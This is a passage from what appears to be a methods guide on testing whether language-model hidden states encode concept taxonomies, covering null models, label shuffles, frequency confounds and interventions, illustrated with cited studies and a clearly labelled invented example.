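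Researchers should remove outlier tokens before they fit the matched Gaussian. If one of 1,000 hidden states is 1,000 long and the rest are short, the variance along its direction is about 1,000. The Gaussian then draws every point with a standard deviation of about 32 in that direction, even though all but one of the real states are short. A difference from the matched Gaussian also doesn't establish a tree, since separate clusters without nesting would produce one.

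In a label-shuffling test, the p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels, counting the real labels as one of the shuffles. A small hierarchy limits how low the p-value can go, because many shuffles leave the hierarchy unchanged. The labels bird, fish, flower and tree have 24 orderings but form only three different hierarchies, since swapping bird and fish, for example, changes nothing. The p-value therefore can't fall much below 1/3, however clear the pattern is. For the seven-node taxonomy, 8 of the 5,040 orderings give the same hierarchy, so the limit is about 0.0016.

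Random nested categories can come from the whole vocabulary, to test the parent category, or from a real parent, to test the child.

An untrained model usually has a different participation ratio from a trained one, which is enough to change delta, so each model needs its own matched Gaussian. Researchers can match for frequency by sorting words into frequency bands and shuffling labels only within each band.

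The null data must go through every step that the real data went through, including any search for the best result. If a study reports the best of 30 layers, and each layer has an independent 5% chance of passing the test when there is no hierarchy, the chance that at least one passes is 79%. The best layer in the real data should therefore be compared with the best layer in each shuffle.

### How much the choice matters

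Four recent papers show how strongly a result can depend on the null model. Their null comparisons address other questions, but the same methods would work for testing whether a model's concepts form a taxonomy.

The largest contrast comes from *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026), which identifies the directions in which a small change to a hidden state most affects a model's next-token probabilities. It describes each direction by the resulting change in each word's probability, then measures how much the top six directions overlap between models. For models from different families, the overlap was 0.698.

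The real overlap is 28 times the 0.025 obtained by shuffling the words, but this comparison overstates the effect because the models assign high probability to many of the same words, and those words' probabilities change most in any case. A second null kept the size of each word's change and randomised only the directions. It gave an overlap of 0.636, which is 0.063 below the real value before rounding (95% interval 0.056 to 0.070). This difference is small but not zero. Picozzi describes it as about 9% of the raw overlap, and it is about 17% of the gap between the second null and a perfect overlap of 1.

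The baseline also depends on the similarity measure. When Picozzi shuffled the rows of the data to break the match between two models, centred kernel alignment still averaged 0.316, while a rank correlation between tables of distances averaged 0.001. A raw score of 0.35 would therefore be close to chance on the first measure but far above chance on the second.

In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) compare concept vectors with random directions. They order the principal directions of the unembedding vectors from largest to smallest variance, then plot the cumulative share of a concept vector's squared length against the cumulative share of variance. A curve below the diagonal means that the concept lies mostly in low-variance directions. The signed area between the curve and the diagonal averaged −0.282 across 17 models and was negative in all of them.

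Random directions also give negative areas. Suppose the top 10% of directions hold 40% of the variance, with equal variances within the top 10% and within the rest. A random direction has about 10% of its squared length in the top part, so its curve is at 10% where the diagonal is at 40%, and the area is −0.15. In the real models, random directions had areas between −0.16 and −0.28. Concept vectors had areas 0.082 lower than random directions on average, less than a third of the raw effect, and were lower in only 13 of the 17 models.

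This null matches the variances of the unembedding vectors but not those of the hidden states that the concept vectors come from. If hidden states vary mostly in directions where unembedding vectors vary little, the difference between the hidden states of any two unrelated words would also score low. Scoring such differences for random word pairs would test this. Acharya and colleagues did use random pairs for the unembedding vectors, which averaged about −0.10, compared with about +0.07 for real concepts.

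Khan, Chlenski and Pe'er (2025), in *Hyperbolic Genome Embeddings*, apply delta to vectors for DNA sequences. They point out that earlier studies compared high-dimensional data with a two-dimensional sphere or disc, even though delta falls as the number of dimensions rises. They instead use an isotropic Gaussian with the same number of dimensions as the data as their baseline. They report that 25 of 43 data sets had significantly lower deltas than the baseline.

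A comparison cloud with the same number of dimensions as the data can still have a different participation ratio. In 1,000 dimensions, a structureless cloud with a ratio of 100 has a mean delta about three times that of an even cloud, while a cloud stretched almost into a line can have a lower mean delta than the even cloud. This could explain some of the 25 results, because the vectors come from networks trained to sort sequences into classes, often only two, which can spread the vectors along a single direction.

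Khan and colleagues also tested three DNA language models, one of which was less tree-like than the Gaussian. They suggest this may be because the model has more dimensions. But the Gaussian had the same number of dimensions, so a low participation ratio is a more likely explanation. Comparing the model with a Gaussian that has the same covariance would test both explanations.

David and Fomin (2026) avoided this problem in *Context is King* by shuffling labels on the real vectors. They told models that the days of the week follow a new order and averaged the hidden states for each day over many prompts. They centred these averages and correlated the cosine distances between them with the distances between the days around a circle in the new order. In Gemma-31B, the rank correlation averaged 0.87 for the new order and −0.03 for the usual one.

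To check that the narrow cone hadn't produced this result, David and Fomin shuffled the days among the vectors 2,000 times, which preserves the cone and all lengths and angles. In both of the large models they tested, all ten new orders did better than almost all the shuffles, with p-values of at most 0.008. As with small trees, the p-value has a lower limit, here about 0.003, because 14 of the 5,040 orderings describe the same circle.

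The paper also includes a hierarchy, although the published label shuffle covers only the orders. When a prompt arranged unrelated nouns in a tree of parents and children, nouns at the same depth had similar hidden states. But parents and their children were the farthest apart, the opposite of what path lengths in the tree would predict. The result is therefore evidence of levels, and David and Fomin don't claim that the hidden states faithfully reproduce the tree.

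The evidence for branches is weaker and comes from assigning the nouns to new places in the tree. In all 12 comparisons, a pair of nouns was closer when the prompt made them siblings, though this effect shrank when the prompt no longer listed siblings together. Reassigning the nouns is a stronger test than shuffling labels because it changes the hierarchy the model reads, which researchers can't do with WordNet.

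### A procedure in eight steps

1. State the claim, including which tree and which levels of it, and what result would count against it.
2. Choose the vectors and the distance before looking at the results.
3. Inspect the outlier tokens, and repeat the analysis without them.
4. Report the mean cosine, the top-component share and the participation ratio.
5. Compute the test statistic on the raw vectors and on the corrected ones.
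6. Compare both results with a null model that keeps the anisotropy and any other likely cause.
7. Test words that played no part in estimating the directions or categories.
8. If the claim is that the model uses the hierarchy, change the relevant part of the hidden states and measure the effect on the output.

### An invented example

The following data set is invented so that the right answer is known. It has 80 nouns: 20 birds, 20 fish, 20 flowers and 20 trees. In each group of animals, 15 words are common and 5 are rare. In each group of plants, 5 are common and 15 are rare. Each noun's hidden state is the sum of these perpendicular parts:

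- a common offset of length 30
- a frequency coordinate, which is 10 for common words and −10 for rare ones
- a branch coordinate, which is 3 for animals and −3 for plants
- a coordinate that is 2 for birds and −2 for fish, and another that is 2 for flowers and −2 for trees
- 100 coordinates of random noise, each with a variance of 1

The claim is that animals and plants form two branches, each divided into two groups. Distances are squared Euclidean, and each part contributes to them separately. The *branch gap* is the average distance between words from different branches minus the average distance between words from the same branch. The *group gap* is the average distance between words from different groups in the same branch minus the average distance between words from the same group.

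If "robin" were the first word of its text and had a hidden state of length 1,000, it would add about 25,000 to both averages used to compute the branch gap, far more than any difference between animals and plants. Placing "robin" in the middle of a sentence solves this problem.

Without the outlier, the mean cosine is 0.81, the top component holds 48% of the variance, and the participation ratio is about 4. Full whitening would make all 80 words equally far apart, so the correction used here is to centre the vectors and remove the top component. Ignoring small random fluctuations, the results are:

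| | Branch gap | Group gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raw vectors | 132 | 8 |
| Plain shuffle, average | 0 | 0 |
| Plain shuffle, 95% of results below | 15 | 14 |
| Frequency-matched shuffle, average | 98 | −8 |
| Frequency-matched shuffle, 95% of results below | 101 | −6 |
| Top component removed | 19 | 16 |

For the branch gap, the plain shuffle reassigns the labels "animal" and "plant" among all 80 words, while the matched shuffle reassigns them separately among common words and among rare words. For the group gap, both shuffles keep each word in its branch.

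The raw branch gap of 132 is far above anything the plain shuffle produces, but most of it comes from frequency. A common and a rare word are 400 apart on the frequency coordinate. Such pairs make up 62.5% of different-branch pairs and 38.5% of same-branch pairs, which adds 96 to the gap. The branch coordinate adds the other 36. The matched shuffle keeps the part due to frequency, so the gap with the real labels exceeds the matched shuffle's gap by 34, about a quarter of the raw effect.

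For the group gap, the matched shuffle makes the effect easier to see. About 15% of plain shuffles do at least as well as the real groups, because they randomly give one group more common words than the other. The matched shuffle removes this source of variation, and the real gap is 16 above its average. (That average is negative because no word forms a pair with itself, so pairs within a group differ in frequency slightly more often.)

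Removing the top component also recovers the group gap of 16, but it cuts the branch gap to 19, about half of the true 36. Since animals are more common than plants in this data set, the top component contains part of the difference between the branches.

Testing on left-out words doesn't solve the frequency problem by itself. Suppose researchers use half of the common and half of the rare words in each branch to estimate the direction from the average plant to the average animal, then classify the left-out words by which side of the midpoint they fall on. They get 75% right, the same score a rule using only frequency would get, because the direction mostly follows frequency and puts every common plant among the animals. If they instead estimate the direction separately for common and rare words and average the two, the effect of frequency cancels and they classify nearly all the left-out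 words correctly.

### Testing use by the model

Interventions need controls as well. David and Fomin replaced the hidden state of one day with that of another and asked the model which day comes next. Gemma-31B always answered with the day after the replacement, using the new order if the prompt had defined one and the usual order if not. When they used a random vector of the same length instead, the model gave that answer only 14% of the time, which is chance for seven days. This shows that the model uses the day's identity together with the order in the prompt, but as they acknowledge, it doesn't show which direction in the hidden state carries the order.

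Another option is to train the geometry into a model and see whether its behaviour changes. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, used a task in which all the rules reverse without warning. They trained models to keep the direction for each task feature the same when the other features change. The share of sessions in which a model worked out the reversal from one mistake rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. Training the lower layers helped much less than training the middle or higher ones, so extra training alone doesn't explain the benefit. For a taxonomy, a suitable control would be another copy of the model trained towards a tree with shuffled labels.

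In the invented example, suppose that removing the branch coordinate lowers a model's accuracy on questions such as "Is a robin an animal?" from 95% to 70%, while removing a random direction with the same variance lowers it only to 94%. Suppose also that removing the coordinate that separates birds from fish has no effect on questions such as "Is a robin a bird?" The model would then rely on the branch coordinate, but there would be no evidence that it uses the finer division, even though the geometry contains it.

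### Reading the outcomes

| Beats plain shuffle | Beats matched null | Works on left-out words | Intervention changes output | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Not needed | Not needed | No evidence for this level of the hierarchy in these distances |
| Yes | No | Not needed | Not needed | Something the matched null keeps, such as frequency, can explain the effect |
| No | Yes | Yes | Not tested | A real pattern that a dominant dimension had hidden |
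| Yes | Yes | No | Not needed | The estimate fits particular words and doesn't extend to the category |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The pattern is in the geometry, without evidence that the model uses it |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The pattern is in the geometry, and the model relies on the direction tested |

Each level of the tree needs to be assigned a row separately. In the example, the branches reach the last row, but the groups beat only the matched null and fail the intervention.

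Results from raw and corrected vectors can also fall in different rows. If an effect exceeds the matched null only before the correction, the correction may have removed part of the hierarchy. If it exceeds the null only after the correction, a dominant dimension may have hidden it in the raw vectors. But the correction could also have created the effect, so this second explanation is safe only if the null data went through the same correction.
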